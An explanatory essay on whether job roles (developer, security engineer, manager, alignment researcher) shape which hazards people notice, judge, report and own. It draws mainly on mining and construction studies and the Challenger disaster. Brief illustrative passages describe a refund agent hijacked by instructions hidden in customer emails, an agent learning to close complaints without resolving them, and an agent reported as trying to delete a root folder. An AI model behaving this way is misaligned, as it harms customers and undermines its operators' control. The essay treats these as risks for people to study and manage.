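# How job role shapes which AI risks practitioners perceive and report

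## What does it mean to say that a job shapes the risks a person sees?

People who do different jobs in the same workplace often name different dangers and disagree about how serious they are. Safety researchers have long studied this in physically dangerous industries such as mining and construction. The question now arises for AI practitioners, the people paid to research, build, test, manage or govern AI systems. If what they notice depends on their job role (the tasks, targets and authority they have at work), then it matters a good deal whom a company asks about risk.

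Suppose a retailer handles refunds with an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal with little human supervision. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and sends money back. The developer worries that errors will compound, so that a misread order number leads to a wrong payment five steps later. The product manager worries that customers will find the agent slow and ask for a human. A security engineer sees that anyone can email the agent, so a fraudster could hide instructions in a message and the agent might follow them. An alignment researcher, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, wants to know what the company rewarded during training. If it rewarded closing complaints, the agent may have learned to close them without resolving them.

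That example is only an illustration, and the risks that real people in these jobs see may overlap far more (plenty of developers know about malicious emails). But something like it does happen. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. One described an agent that the company's cybersecurity team had flagged for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a machine. This anecdote can't show that the developer would have missed the problem, and because Lee and colleagues interviewed only developers, their study can't compare them with people in other jobs.

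### Notice, judge, report, own

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an unguarded edge on a building site or a model that can misuse a tool. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI companies argue that their systems are safe, uses nearly the same definition and counts goal misspecification as a hazard. Goal misspecification happens when developers set an objective that only roughly represents what they want, as with the refund agent and its closed complaints. The glossary by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defines hazards a little more narrowly, as events and activities that could cause harm, which seems to exclude the unguarded edge. The wider definition works better for comparing jobs because a lot of what safety staff look for is bad conditions that have existed for months.

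Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how bad that harm would be. The same hazard can carry very different risks depending on where it occurs. An agent that deletes folders does little harm on an isolated test machine, but it could do severe harm on the servers that hold a hospital's records.

In *Defining hazard from the mine worker's perspective*, Eiter, Kosmoski and Connor (2016) separate these ideas into a sequence in which a miner has to identify a hazard and then understand its risk before deciding what to do about it. In an organisation, the person who notices a hazard often can't fix it, so the sequence needs two more steps, making four in total.

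Researchers usually measure noticing, or hazard recognition, as the share of known hazards that a person finds. Eiter and colleagues report that 90% has been the standard for mastery in such tests, and that workers tend to fall short of it.

Judging, or risk perception, is a person's estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is once they have noticed the hazard. People often use *risk perception* loosely to mean both noticing and judging, which is confusing because someone can be good at one and poor at the other.

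Reporting means telling someone with the power to act, inside or outside the organisation, about a hazard or an incident. According to *Occupational Health Hazards*, an article on workers' complaints to government institutions, workers who know that conditions are unacceptable may still not know whom to consult, and so come to accept them as part of the day's work.

The last step is owning the risk. A risk owner is the named person with the duty and authority to manage a given risk. The *Risk Owner* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, takes its definition from an international standard and requires both accountability and authority. An engineer who is blamed when the agent misbehaves but can't delay a launch is not a risk owner in this sense, and neither is an executive who could delay the launch but has never been told that the risk is theirs to manage. Packt's *Risk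 owners and control owners*, a passage from a handbook for risk staff, warns that a risk with no owner may go unnoticed altogether, so a failure at this step can also cause a failure at the first step, noticing the risk.

The fraudster's email could get past the team at any of the four steps. There may be nobody on the team who reads incoming mail the way an attacker would. The developer might think of the trick but assume that no one would bother with it for the price of a pair of shoes. The security engineer might take it seriously but mention it only over lunch. Or someone might report it, but the product and security teams each think the other is responsible, so the report stays in a shared inbox. The retailer loses the same amount in each case, but the four failures need very different remedies.

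The losses at each stage also multiply. Suppose a team notices 80% of its serious hazards, judges 80% of those to be serious, reports 80% of what it judges serious, and finds an owner for 80% of what it reports. Only about 41% of the serious hazards (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) then reach someone with the duty and power to deal with them. A group that finds more hazards can still pass on fewer. If one group finds 90% of hazards and reports 30% of those, it passes on 27% of the total, while a group that finds 50% and reports 80% of those passes on 40%.

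This is why it matters which step a study measures. A questionnaire that asks people to rate ten listed risks can't show whether they would have noticed those risks themselves. In *We are not Future-ready* (2025), an interview study of AI developers in Europe, participants were given five categories of privacy risk to rank by urgency. They agreed on little beyond a rough top three, and one of them remarked that people at different levels of a hierarchy have different priorities. These results show how the developers judged the risks, but not whether they would have thought of all five categories unprompted.

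### The jobs in a frontier AI company

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its staff do many kinds of work, and these are the main ones:

- Pretraining researchers run the first and most computationally expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns patterns from very large amounts of data.
- Post-training researchers take the resulting model and refine its abilities and behaviour, for instance by rewarding good answers.
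- Product staff decide what to build with the model, for whom, and when to ship it.
- Security engineers protect the company's systems, its products and the models themselves from attack and theft.
- Policy staff deal with governments and work out the company's position on matters such as privacy.
- Evaluation staff test what a model can do and how it fails, before and after release, sometimes by playing the attacker.
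- Alignment researchers study whether models act as people intend, and often look ahead to systems more powerful than today's.
- Lawyers judge what the law and the company's contracts allow, and what the company owes its regulators.
- Executives set targets and budgets and have the last word on a release.

The boundaries between these jobs are loose. On its careers page *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tells applicants that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering". Some jobs exist to link different kinds of work. Anthropic has advertised for a *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards*, to connect its research, product and safety teams, and the team that runs its models, when a model launches. A job title is therefore only a rough guide to what someone does all day, and a study that sorts AI staff by title will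 probably obscure any differences between roles.

The groups also differ greatly in size. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI*. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That is a rough estimate, and it depends on whether one counts people such as security engineers. Still, a random sample of staff from such a company will consist mostly of people whose main job is not safety.

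### A weak claim and a strong one

"Your job shapes the risks you see" can mean two things, and people slide between them easily.

The weak form of the claim is that if you know someone's job, you can guess better than chance which risks they will name or rate highly. There is decent support for this outside AI. Song and Zhang (2022), in *The Differences in Risk Perception between Practitioners in the Non-Coal-Mining Industry*, surveyed 402 miners, managers and technical experts in China. Managers gave the risk of accidents the highest average score (3.88, against 3.71 for experts and 3.55 for miners). But they gave occupational disease the lowest (3.88, against 4.14 for experts and 3.90 for miners), because the other two groups rated disease higher than accidents while the managers' average stayed the same. *Social Dialogue and Psychosocial Risk Management* reports a similar pattern. Managers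 were more aware of general safety risks, and employee representatives were somewhat more aware of psychosocial ones, the risks that working conditions pose to mental health. Which group is more worried therefore depends on the risk.

In its strong form, the claim is causal, meaning that the same person would come to see different risks in a different job. Song and Zhang's survey can't establish that. Its experts came from 20 universities and its miners from two lead–zinc mines, so the groups differed in employer, daily surroundings and very likely education, as well as in job.

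A difference that the job itself causes is a role effect. A selection effect is a difference that arises because people with certain views or training choose certain jobs, or because employers choose them. Both can be at work in the same gap, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose an agent has ten known hazards, and security engineers find seven of them on average while developers find four. Now imagine that those same security engineers had spent their careers as developers, and that in this imaginary history they would have found six. Then the gap of three splits like this:

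7 − 4 = (7 − 6) + (6 − 4) = 1 + 2

Of the three hazards in the gap, one is the role effect, the difference the job made for these people. The other two are due to selection, since these people would have seen more hazards than the average developer in either job. Researchers can't observe the six hazards these people would have seen as developers, because nobody has lived both careers. They have to estimate that number, for example by following people who change jobs or by comparing people in different jobs who have the same training.

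Selection is plausible in AI companies. Anthropic's advertisement for a research engineer in alignment science described work on risks from powerful future systems and addressed people who care about making AI "helpful, honest, and harmless". Someone who finds such risks far-fetched is unlikely to apply. If alignment researchers worry more about powerful future systems than product managers do, their jobs may have done little to cause the difference.

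Much practical advice requires only the weak form. To interpret a survey of AI practitioners, a reader needs to know only that researchers and product managers answer differently. If most respondents are researchers, the results will lean towards researchers' answers, whether the work changed their minds or they already held those views when they started. The weak form is also enough to justify inviting a security engineer and a lawyer to a launch review, because the review draws on what they already know.

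A company that sends its developers to the security team for six months, hoping they will come back alert to attacks, is assuming a role effect, meaning that the job itself changes which risks a person sees. So is a company that rewrites developers' targets to make them look harder for hazards, or that names a risk owner in the hope that this person will start noticing the risk. Naming an owner so that somebody has the authority to act requires neither form of the claim. If the strong form is true and jobs do change what people see, this has a drawback for safety teams, because a security engineer who joins one permanently may, after a year or two, see much the same risks as everyone else on it.

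### What kinds of evidence exist

Interviews are the most common evidence on AI practitioners. They show how people think but are poor evidence of what caused them to think that way. Eiter and colleagues' mining study illustrates both points. Of the eight miners they interviewed, seven named as critical the hazards they met in their daily work. A man who loaded trucks in the pit put falling rock first. For a man who ran and maintained the processing plant, locking machinery off before working on it came first, and neither the loader nor a haul-truck driver mentioned it. People with a special fear of falling rock are unlikely to seek out jobs in the pit, so this looks more like a role effect than like selection. But the interviewers had asked for hazards the miners came across *when doing their jobs*, so the answers were likely to vary by job anyway.

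Questionnaires such as Song and Zhang's reach more people and let researchers compare groups properly, mostly on the judging step. Controlled tests go further by showing everyone the same scene. Perlman, Sacks and Barak, in *Hazard recognition and risk perception in construction*, asked 61 people to look for the hazards in a typical construction project and, separately, to assess the level of risk and estimate the probability and severity of accidents. Researchers can use this design to distinguish people who missed a hazard from those who saw it but did not consider it serious. There is enough construction research on these two abilities that Sun, Chang and colleagues reviewed it as a field in *A systematic review of hazard recognition and risk perception research*.

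Even a test that controls what everyone looks at leaves the strong form open, because the experimenters don't decide who becomes a safety director and who becomes a site superintendent. The safety directors in Perlman and colleagues' test found more hazards than the superintendents, and the explanation offered was experience and formal safety training. If that's right, a company might get much of the benefit by training its superintendents without changing their jobs.

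Most of the controlled evidence comes from outside AI, and similar evidence about AI may be slow to arrive. To score how many hazards someone found, a researcher needs a full list of them. Experts can make one for a photograph of a building site by noting the missing guardrails and loose cables. Nobody has a full list for a new AI agent, and the hazards left off an incomplete one may be those that matter most.

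## Do managers, safety specialists and workers recognise different hazards?

When researchers show everyone the same scene and count the hazards each person finds, people who work in safety usually find the most. Managers found more than workers in one such test, but those managers inspected sites for hazards as part of their job. Almost no studies have measured whether the groups find different hazards or just different numbers of the same ones. All the studies in this section come from mines, building sites and industrial plants, so any conclusion about AI practitioners is an inference.

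### Who finds the most hazards

*Recognizing Mine Site Hazards* (Eiter, Bellanca and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of hazard recognition in a laboratory of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The 49 participants stood inside a circular screen ten metres across and viewed 32 panoramic pictures of a stone quarry. Eight pictures had no hazards, and the other 24 contained 101 in total, such as an uncovered hole in the floor or a blocked fire extinguisher. Participants had up to two minutes with each picture and pressed a button whenever they spotted a hazard. Eye-tracking glasses showed the researchers which hazard they meant.

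Safety professionals found 61% of the hazards on average, miners with more than two years' experience 56%, newer miners 50% and mining students 47%. The best individual score was 78%, well short of the 90% that researchers treat as mastery. The gap between safety professionals and students was statistically significant. The five-point gap between safety professionals and experienced miners could easily be due to chance, because those groups had only 12 and 11 members.

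The scoring may also have favoured the safety professionals. Former mine inspectors and mine safety staff helped choose the 101 hazards, so a miner who noticed something they had left out got no credit for it. A test that scored AI staff against a list of hazards written by alignment researchers would probably favour alignment researchers for the same reason.

The ranking was similar on building sites. In Perlman and colleagues' test, safety directors did better than both superintendents and a group of civil engineering students. The researchers had expected the superintendents, who run a site from day to day, to come first. The directors' experience and training may not explain their lead, because the researchers saw no apparent correlation across participants between skill at finding hazards and either hours of safety training or years of work. Perhaps the directors had a different kind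 of training, or perhaps looking for hazards every day helps. The sample of 61 people may also have been too small to reveal a modest correlation.

In *Identify the Influence of Risk Attitude, Work Experience, and Safety Training* (2020), mineworkers' recognition of hazards depended on their attitude to risk and on whether they had worked specifically in safety, while training on particular hazards made no difference. This gives some support to the idea that looking for hazards every day makes people better at recognising them, although people who are already good at it may be more likely to take safety jobs.

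Ordinary work experience helps too. In *An Investigation on the Influence of Operation Experience on Virtual Hazard Perception*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed 25 electrical workers three drawings containing 17 hazards. Experts in electrical safety did best, and workers with at least five years' experience missed fewer hazards than those with less than one. The study's conclusion that years of work don't necessarily help is easy to misread. It was based on accuracy, defined as the share of the things a worker pointed to that really were hazards, and the experienced workers were no more accurate than the newcomers. The number of hazards missed is much closer to the usual measure of hazard recognition.

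*The Discrepancy of Risk Perception Between Workers and Managers* (2025), a Chinese study of brain responses, found that managers correctly identified more hazards than workers, by somewhere between 2 and 12 percentage points. The researchers recruited 28 workers and 28 managers from two construction companies, and had usable data from 20 workers and 18 managers. Each person had five seconds to decide whether a photograph showed a hazard, which 80 of the 115 photographs did. Managers' brains also responded more strongly about a fifth of a second after a photograph appeared, which the researchers took as a sign that managers were checking harder for conflicting information. Recordings like these can show when the two groups' responses differ, but they don't explain why.

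These managers, though, were project managers and safety managers who inspected sites, got hazards fixed and ran safety training, so the study is closer to a comparison of workers with safety specialists. The managers also had more education and more systematic safety training than the workers. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison captures the joint effect of role, education and training.

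In *Mining workers ability to identify hazards using a picture survey*, Bahn (2013) tested 54 people whom an underground mining contractor in Western Australia had just hired. At the end of a one-day safety induction, they looked for hazards in six pictures of the contractor's worksites. Bahn and the contractor had agreed on ten hazards per picture, and the average participant found 4.3 of them. The 14 exploration workers, who drill small samples of rock to locate ore, averaged 5.2. The 29 production workers averaged 4.3, the nine maintenance workers 4.0 and the two office administrators 1.7. Bahn also reports that the three people about to become supervisors did poorly, but that is too small a group to tell us much about supervisors.

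Exploration workers scored best in *The Impact of Job, Site, and Industry Experience on Worker Health* (Haas, Eiter and colleagues, 2019), but their lead over production workers may be due to chance. The spread of scores within each group implies that the gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, the usual measure of how much such a gap varies by chance. The paper suggests that exploration workers did best because they see more parts of a mine, but these workers had not yet started the job. If the gap is real, their earlier jobs might explain it, since two-thirds of the recruits had worked in mining before. Scores differed far more between individuals than between jobs. Among recruits new to mining, one person found 4 of the 60 hazards and another found all 60.

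Experienced staff did not always do well in the workshops that Bahn (2013), in *Workplace hazard identification and management*, ran with 77 employees of an underground mine. Teams listed the hazards in their work areas under four headings: obvious, trivial, emerging and hidden. Most teams listed 8 to 12 under each, but some of the longest-serving staff and some supervisors found few. In a second workshop, a team with an average of 12 years underground could not think of any way to control the emerging hazards, and a team of managers also struggled. Because people worked in teams, a team's total may reflect its most talkative member rather than its typical one.

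Haas and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted the quarry test results by time in current job. Scores were lowest in the first year, rose gradually and then fell among those who had held the same job for over 20 years. Few participants had close to that much experience, so the late fall may not be real.

### Why managers do better in some studies and worse in others

Part of the contradiction arises only because the studies use job titles differently. The Chinese managers inspected sites for hazards, Perlman and colleagues' superintendents ran sites, and Bahn's supervisors were about to lead crews underground. A safety manager might count as a manager in one study and as a safety specialist in another. There is little sign that managers without safety duties find more hazards than workers do.

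Much of the evidence in the workers' favour concerns risk perception rather than hazard recognition. Cooper (1997), in *Evidence from Safety Culture that Risk Perception is Culturally Determined*, asked people in the British construction industry to rate 71 unsafe acts and conditions on how often each occurred, how likely it was to injure someone and how bad the injury would be, then multiplied the three ratings together. The table gives the averages for 69 site operatives and 110 site managers.

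| Category | Operatives | Site managers |
|---|---|---|
| Housekeeping | 88.5 | 55.2 |
| Scaffolding | 83.1 | 55.2 |
| Mechanical plant | 79.7 | 45.5 |
| Roofing | 78.3 | 63.6 |
| Excavations | 75.6 | 45.8 |
| Access to heights | 72.1 | 48.2 |
| Personal protective equipment | 69.1 | 45.9 |

The operatives gave higher ratings in every category, and the gaps for housekeeping, mechanical plant and access to heights were statistically significant. Cooper concludes that managers underestimate risks but concedes that nobody knows which group is right. Bellanca, Eiter and colleagues (2018) had the same problem in *The Effect of Work Experience on Risk Assessment Skills* when they needed a benchmark for the risk of mining hazards. They used the average ratings of safety professionals because, they explain, no objective standard exists.

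The groups in Cooper's survey disagreed most consistently about frequency. In five of the seven categories, operatives rated unsafe events as significantly more frequent than managers did. The operatives may well be right, since they are on site all day and crews might behave better when a manager walks past. If so, managers gave lower ratings partly because they see less of the site, and a manager who spent more time there might give higher ones.

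Weyman and Clarke (2003), in *Investigating the influence of organizational role on perceptions of risk*, showed pictures of risky behaviour to several groups of staff in deep coal mines, repeating a method that Östberg had used with forestry workers in 1980. The groups largely agreed on which behaviours were the riskiest, but people who worked closest to a hazard rated it as more dangerous than those further away or with less experience of it.

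Chemical plants fit the pattern as well. At the largest of five that Cooper surveyed, 271 process workers averaged 3.58 on a scale of perceived risk, where a lower score means a more negative view. The 79 supervisors averaged 3.63 and the 60 managers 4.61. The supervisors' average was much closer to the workers' than we would expect if authority changed people's views. Counting repeat visits and surveys in manufacturing and food processing, Cooper compared managers with process workers ten times and found a significant gap in nine. The exception was a repeat visit to a small plant after a programme to improve safety behaviour. Such programmes might bring the two groups' views closer together, but at another plant the gap grew after a similar programme.

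Closeness to the danger can't be the whole explanation, because it fits nuclear workers less well. Cooper describes a survey by Lee, MacDonald and Coote of 5,295 people in the nuclear industry. Line managers and craft workers thought the plant riskier than process, laboratory and office workers did, although process workers are presumably among those nearest to the danger. Process and craft workers were also more confident than managers that they could control the risks. Familiarity may make people feel safe as well as more aware of what can go wrong.

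Answers may also depend on whose safety the question is about. Bellanca and colleagues mention research in which construction workers underestimated the risk that ladders and scaffolding posed to themselves but rated the same hazard as riskier for a co-worker. Workers might therefore look complacent in a survey that asks "could this hurt you?" and cautious in one that asks about workers in general.

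Song and Zhang found that managers rated accidents as a greater risk than miners did, which seems to contradict Cooper and Weyman and Clarke, but the studies asked different questions. Song and Zhang asked about accidents in non-coal mines generally, whereas the British researchers asked about particular unsafe acts. A manager who reads accident reports from across the industry could reasonably think that mining is dangerous and that loose planks are rare on the company's own site. The gap that Song and Zhang found was also limited, because managers and miners differed on the overall size of the risk but not significantly on how likely accidents were or how severe they would be.

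In *Are Construction Managers from Mars and Workers from Venus?*, Namian, Tafazzoli and colleagues (2022) asked 133 US construction professionals to score 33 pairs of statements about safety, including some about spotting hazards. Managers scored themselves on statements such as "I have sufficient safety knowledge" and then scored workers on the same thing, while workers did the reverse. The two scores differed significantly in 26 of the 33 pairs, and each group rated itself higher in all four areas of safety the survey covered. The survey shows that each group doubts the other's judgement, which is a problem if one has to act on the other's warnings. It doesn't settle which group is better, because the groups rated their own skill and can't both be right.

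*Perceptions of Safety Among Construction Professionals*, a thesis based on a survey of 31 managerial staff and 87 field workers, reports that managers viewed the workers' safety more favourably than the workers themselves did, including on hazard perception. This is compatible with the results of Namian and colleagues, because managers can think that workers know less about safety than managers do and still rate the workers' safety higher than the workers do.

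Training doesn't reliably make safety specialists and workers agree about risk either. *Safety disconnect*, by Lafuente, Abad and Vaillant, compared 558 employees with 215 safety experts in Spanish construction. Workers with more safety training thought their work less safe, while experts with more training thought it safer. Lafuente and colleagues attribute the experts' view to overconfidence, but highly trained experts may instead tend to work for firms that take safety seriously and whose sites really are safer. Either way, safety specialists are not always the most worried about a risk, even if they are usually the best at spotting hazards.

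### More hazards, or different ones?

Suppose a safety professional and an experienced miner inspect a quarry together. If they match the averages in Eiter and colleagues' test, the safety professional finds 61% of the hazards and the miner 56%. Their combined total depends on how much the two lists overlap. If the miner finds only things that the safety professional also found, the pair stays at 61%. If the lists overlap as little as possible, the pair finds everything. In between, if one person's success with a hazard has no bearing on the other's, the pair finds

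1 − (0.39 × 0.44) ≈ 83%

On the same assumption, two safety professionals would find 1 − (0.39 × 0.39), or about 85%, of the hazards. Judging by the averages alone, a safety professional should therefore work with another safety professional rather than a miner. A miner would be the better partner only if miners tend to find the hazards that safety professionals miss, which can't be determined from average scores.

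There is only weak evidence that managers, safety specialists and workers recognise different hazards. In the most direct test, Eiter and colleagues sorted their 101 hazards into 15 types, such as electrical faults, fire, and slips and falls, and found no significant sign that some groups were better at spotting some types. The type of hazard made a large difference to everyone's score, but the groups seemed to find the same types hard. Ignition and explosion hazards were the hardest to spot, followed by fire.

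That result deserves only modest weight. Five of the 15 types contained a single hazard each, and no group had more than 14 people, so the test could have detected only a very large difference between jobs. Eiter and colleagues also put foremen and supervisors in the same groups as labourers, so the test can't show whether managers and workers recognise different hazards.

Other evidence also suggests that people in different jobs share many blind spots. In *Developing hazard recognition skill among the next-generation of construction professionals*, Albert, Jeelani and Han review research on what people in construction overlook. People notice trips and falls more readily than chemicals or radiation. They often miss hazards that cause harm slowly, such as welding fumes, and many stop searching once they have found a few familiar hazards. Inviting people from more jobs won't help much where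 everyone has the same blind spot, but prompts might help more. When Albert and colleagues gave construction students a list of ten energy sources to look for, such as gravity and electricity, and feedback on what they had missed, the students' scores improved.

Some studies hint that people notice different kinds of hazard, but the differences are mostly between experts and novices. In Li and colleagues' test, the experts and experienced workers usually checked the electrical equipment first and then its surroundings, while the newcomers did the opposite. In each drawing, the experts first noticed a wiring or earthing fault of the sort that could cause a major accident. Most of the newcomers missed two particular hazards. All of these people did electrical work, so their search habits probably reflect skill more than job. Bahn's workshops also don't suggest that inexperienced people are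 better at spotting any particular kind of hazard. The least experienced team listed no more than four obvious hazards, two trivial, five emerging and three hidden. In each category, that was fewer than most teams listed.

Job role may matter more once the obvious hazards have passed. *Zero-Risk Interpretation in the Level of Preventive Action Method Implementation* follows a building project over 28 visits. During the first 16, when the foundations, structure, facade and roof were built, the workers and a safety evaluator named similar, obvious risks. Their answers diverged in later visits. But because the comparison includes only one evaluator, it can't separate the effect of the job from that person's individual judgement.

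Risk ratings offer a little more support for the idea that people's jobs affect what they notice. Cooper says that the groups in the construction survey broadly agreed on which categories were riskiest, but the averages in the table only loosely support this. Mechanical plant came third for the operatives and last for the managers, while roofing came first for the managers and fourth for the operatives. The managers' four lowest averages are within three points of each other, however, so their exact order means little. Weyman and Clarke found much closer agreement among coal mine staff. Even a clear difference in ranking would show only that people judge hazards differently once somebody has pointed them out.

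The same limit applies to *Work-Health and Safety-Risk Perceptions of Construction-Industry Stakeholders*, in which Zhang, Lingard and colleagues asked architects, engineers, construction managers and safety professionals to sort photographs of building methods by risk. The sorting shows the pattern of each person's worries rather than a total score, so it is a good way to compare priorities. But because the researchers choose the photographs, it can't show what an architect would have failed to notice on a real site.

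Most researchers who study how people search for hazards haven't recruited the mix of people needed to compare job roles. *A Systematic Review of Eye-Tracking Studies of Construction Safety* lists, for example, one study of 42 construction workers, another of 85 and a third of 47 students. A study that did mix roles had five engineers, five labourers and five students.

The most vivid evidence that people recognise different hazards is therefore still the interviews with eight miners from the previous section, but those interviewers had asked each man about his own job. A better answer may not require a new experiment, because Eiter and colleagues recorded whether each of their 49 participants found each of the 101 hazards. Researchers could use those records to count how many of the hazards each safety professional missed were found by miners, and compare that with how many a second safety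 professional would have found.

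## Why would a job change what a person notices?

The best-known evidence that people's departments shape which company problems they see comes from a small experiment on managers. Dearborn and Simon (1958) gave 23 middle managers from one large company a detailed case about a steel firm and asked which problem its new president should deal with first. According to *I'll See It When I Believe It*, a chapter from a guide to decision-making, 83% of the sales managers chose sales, compared with 29% of the others. The table shows how many managers in each department gave each of the three most common answers. "Organisation" means the need to clarify how the firm organised itself.

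| Department | Managers | Sales | Organisation | Human relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Production | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Accounting | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The three managers who chose human relations worked in public relations, industrial relations and the medical department. If department made no difference, a majority for sales as large as the one among the sales managers would occur by chance only about one time in 30. The same is true of the production managers' preference for organisation. So the difference was probably real, although we can't tell from 23 people at one employer how large it would be elsewhere.

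The question asked managers to think like a president responsible for the whole firm, yet most of those in sales and production chose a problem close to their own work. But Dearborn and Simon did not ask what else the managers had noticed. A sales manager who answered "sales" may well have also seen that the firm was badly organised but thought that problem less urgent.

### Why later studies disagreed

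Walsh (1988) ran a more thorough version of Dearborn and Simon's study, which considered managers' whole careers and used three measures of how they handled an open-ended business problem. These managers were much less narrow than the earlier result had suggested. *The selective perception of managers revisited* (Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 1997) repeated both studies and traced the disagreement to differences in the studies' procedures. Managers saw more broadly when researchers encouraged them to name more problems.

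Suppose a sales manager and a production manager both notice weak sales, a muddled organisation and poor staff relations, and each ranks their own department's problem first. They would give different answers if a researcher asked for one problem, but the same three if asked for three. Choosing the top problem is mostly judging, whereas listing problems is closer to noticing. A company that asks staff for their single biggest worry about a new AI agent would presumably exaggerate the differences between jobs in the same way, though this is an inference from managers reading business cases.

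Beyer and colleagues also found that the links between managers' areas of experience and what they perceived were mostly negative, which a change of question doesn't explain. Experience often went with noticing less, which they call "selective imperception". Perhaps people who work in a field learn what they can safely ignore as well as what to look for. Someone who has sat through hundreds of false alarms has good reason to ignore the next one, but may then miss a real one.

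Work experience may affect what people notice in some areas but not others. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional Background as A Determinant of Executives' Selective Perception*, studied top executives in their own organisations instead of giving them a case to read. The executives' functional background, meaning the kind of department they had worked in, affected which changes they perceived in their organisation's performance but not which changes they perceived in the world outside.

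Two studies cast doubt on the popular theory that experience shapes what people notice by shaping their beliefs. In this theory, a career in finance gives someone a mental model of how companies succeed, and that model determines what they pay attention to. But Beyer and colleagues found that managers' beliefs did not explain the link between their experience and their perceptions. Stimpert and Duhaime (2008), in *How Influential is Experience*, surveyed top managers of large diversified firms and found no association between their careers and their beliefs about how to run such firms.

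Stimpert and Duhaime also note that the wider evidence is inconsistent. Song (1982) found that chief executives from finance, accounting or law were more likely to expand by buying other companies, while those from production or marketing were more likely to build new businesses themselves. Reed and Reed (1989) found no such pattern in a comparable sample of large firms.

A person's career is a poor guide to their general outlook, at least among executives. A job could still affect what a person notices in more ordinary ways, because people in different jobs come across different things, have different training, are rewarded for different results and receive different information.

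### What people deal with every day

What managers handled every day may have mattered more than which department they belonged to in Dearborn and Simon's study. Three of the four accounting managers chose sales, which a preference for their own department would not explain. All three analysed product profitability as part of their jobs, and the accountants were in frequent contact with the product managers in sales. Counting sales and accounting together, eight of the ten managers chose sales, against two of the other thirteen.

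This fits the evidence from building sites, where workers who were on site all day rated unsafe acts as more frequent than their managers did. It may also explain Waller and colleagues' split result. Executives from every department can read the same news about competitors and regulators, but a head of sales sees the sales figures first and in the most detail.

Exposure also affects what people count as normal. Starbuck and Mezias (1996), in *Opening Pandora's Box*, imagine two managers who both know that their industry grew by 10% in a year. A manager used to 3% growth might call that dynamic, while one used to 30% might call it static. Similarly, a developer used to agents that fail one task in three might call an agent that fails one in ten reliable. A lawyer picturing a thousand wrong refunds probably wouldn't. Both have noticed the failures, and they would give the same failure rate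 if a survey asked for it.

Daily contact with something doesn't guarantee an accurate view of it, though. Starbuck and Mezias discuss two studies from the 1970s that compared managers' impressions of how stable their markets were with company accounts and industry statistics. The correlations ranged from −0.29 to 0.21, and more were negative than positive. On average, managers who thought their market was stable were no more likely than others to be in a stable one. Starbuck and Mezias caution that poor questionnaires or unsuitable statistics could have produced the same result.

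### What people have learned to look for

People can also pick out different things from the same material. *Reasoning in the Executive Suite*, a study of the diversified foods industry, compared chief financial officers with vice-presidents of corporate development, whose work includes assessing companies to buy. The researchers gave both groups descriptions of four restaurant chains and recorded them thinking aloud about whether each chain would make a good acquisition.

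The finance chiefs and the vice-presidents both considered a chain's competitors, finances, management and operations, and neither job nor experience seemed to affect how likely an executive was to consider these topics. But the two groups identified different issues within them. There was also modest statistical evidence that the finance chiefs based their overall verdict mainly on financial matters, while the vice-presidents weighed finance and strategy more equally.

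Everyone had the same descriptions, so differences in information can't explain this result. Training is a natural explanation, but daily work and accountability could also contribute. A finance chief spends most days on financial matters and is likely to be blamed for a financial surprise. The researchers could not separate these influences, and they describe the result as a combined effect of role and experience.

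The similarity may matter to AI companies as much as the difference. If a product manager and a security engineer both think to ask "could someone misuse this?", a checklist of broad topics won't show much about what each can contribute. The security engineer's advantage would be knowing the specific ways attackers get in. This is a guess based on a study of people buying restaurants, but it would be easy to check by recording AI staff as they think aloud about the same agent.

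Studies that change what people know without changing their job give better evidence for the effect of training. Albert and colleagues did this with construction students, and their prompts and feedback helped. In Perlman and colleagues' test, however, hours of safety training had no apparent link with skill. Telling people specifically what to look for may help more than sending them on another course.

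### What people are rewarded for

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. The rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint worked badly in the cold, and engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned of this the night before.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by management. He pointed out that if management were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two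 shuttles in 135 flights, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

Feynman considered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to convince the government that NASA was reliable to keep its funding, in which case rewards would have affected what they said but perhaps not what they noticed. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure because poor communication with their own engineers left them badly informed.

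People with a motive to believe something often end up believing it. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* quotes Feynman's verdict that NASA's management "exaggerates the reliability of its product, to the point of fantasy", and reports his view that officials had "fooled themselves" about the O-rings. Hot gas had repeatedly eroded the rings without destroying a shuttle, which officials found reassuring. Feynman thought they should have taken the erosion as a warning, since the rings were not designed to erode. The managers had noticed the hazard, but they judged it in the way that let the flights continue.

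One moment on the night before the launch was unusually close to an experiment on the effect of a job. Thiokol's engineers had advised NASA on a conference call not to launch, and NASA's managers had objected. The engineer Roger Boisjoly testified to the commission that during a break in the call, a senior Thiokol executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had opposed the launch, then supported it.

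Lund's training, experience and evidence were the same before and after the break, and so was everything that had led him to become an engineer, so selection is unlikely to explain why he changed his mind. But he can hardly have stopped noticing the O-rings during one conversation. Lund told the commission that the usual burden of proof was reversed that night, and Thiokol had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

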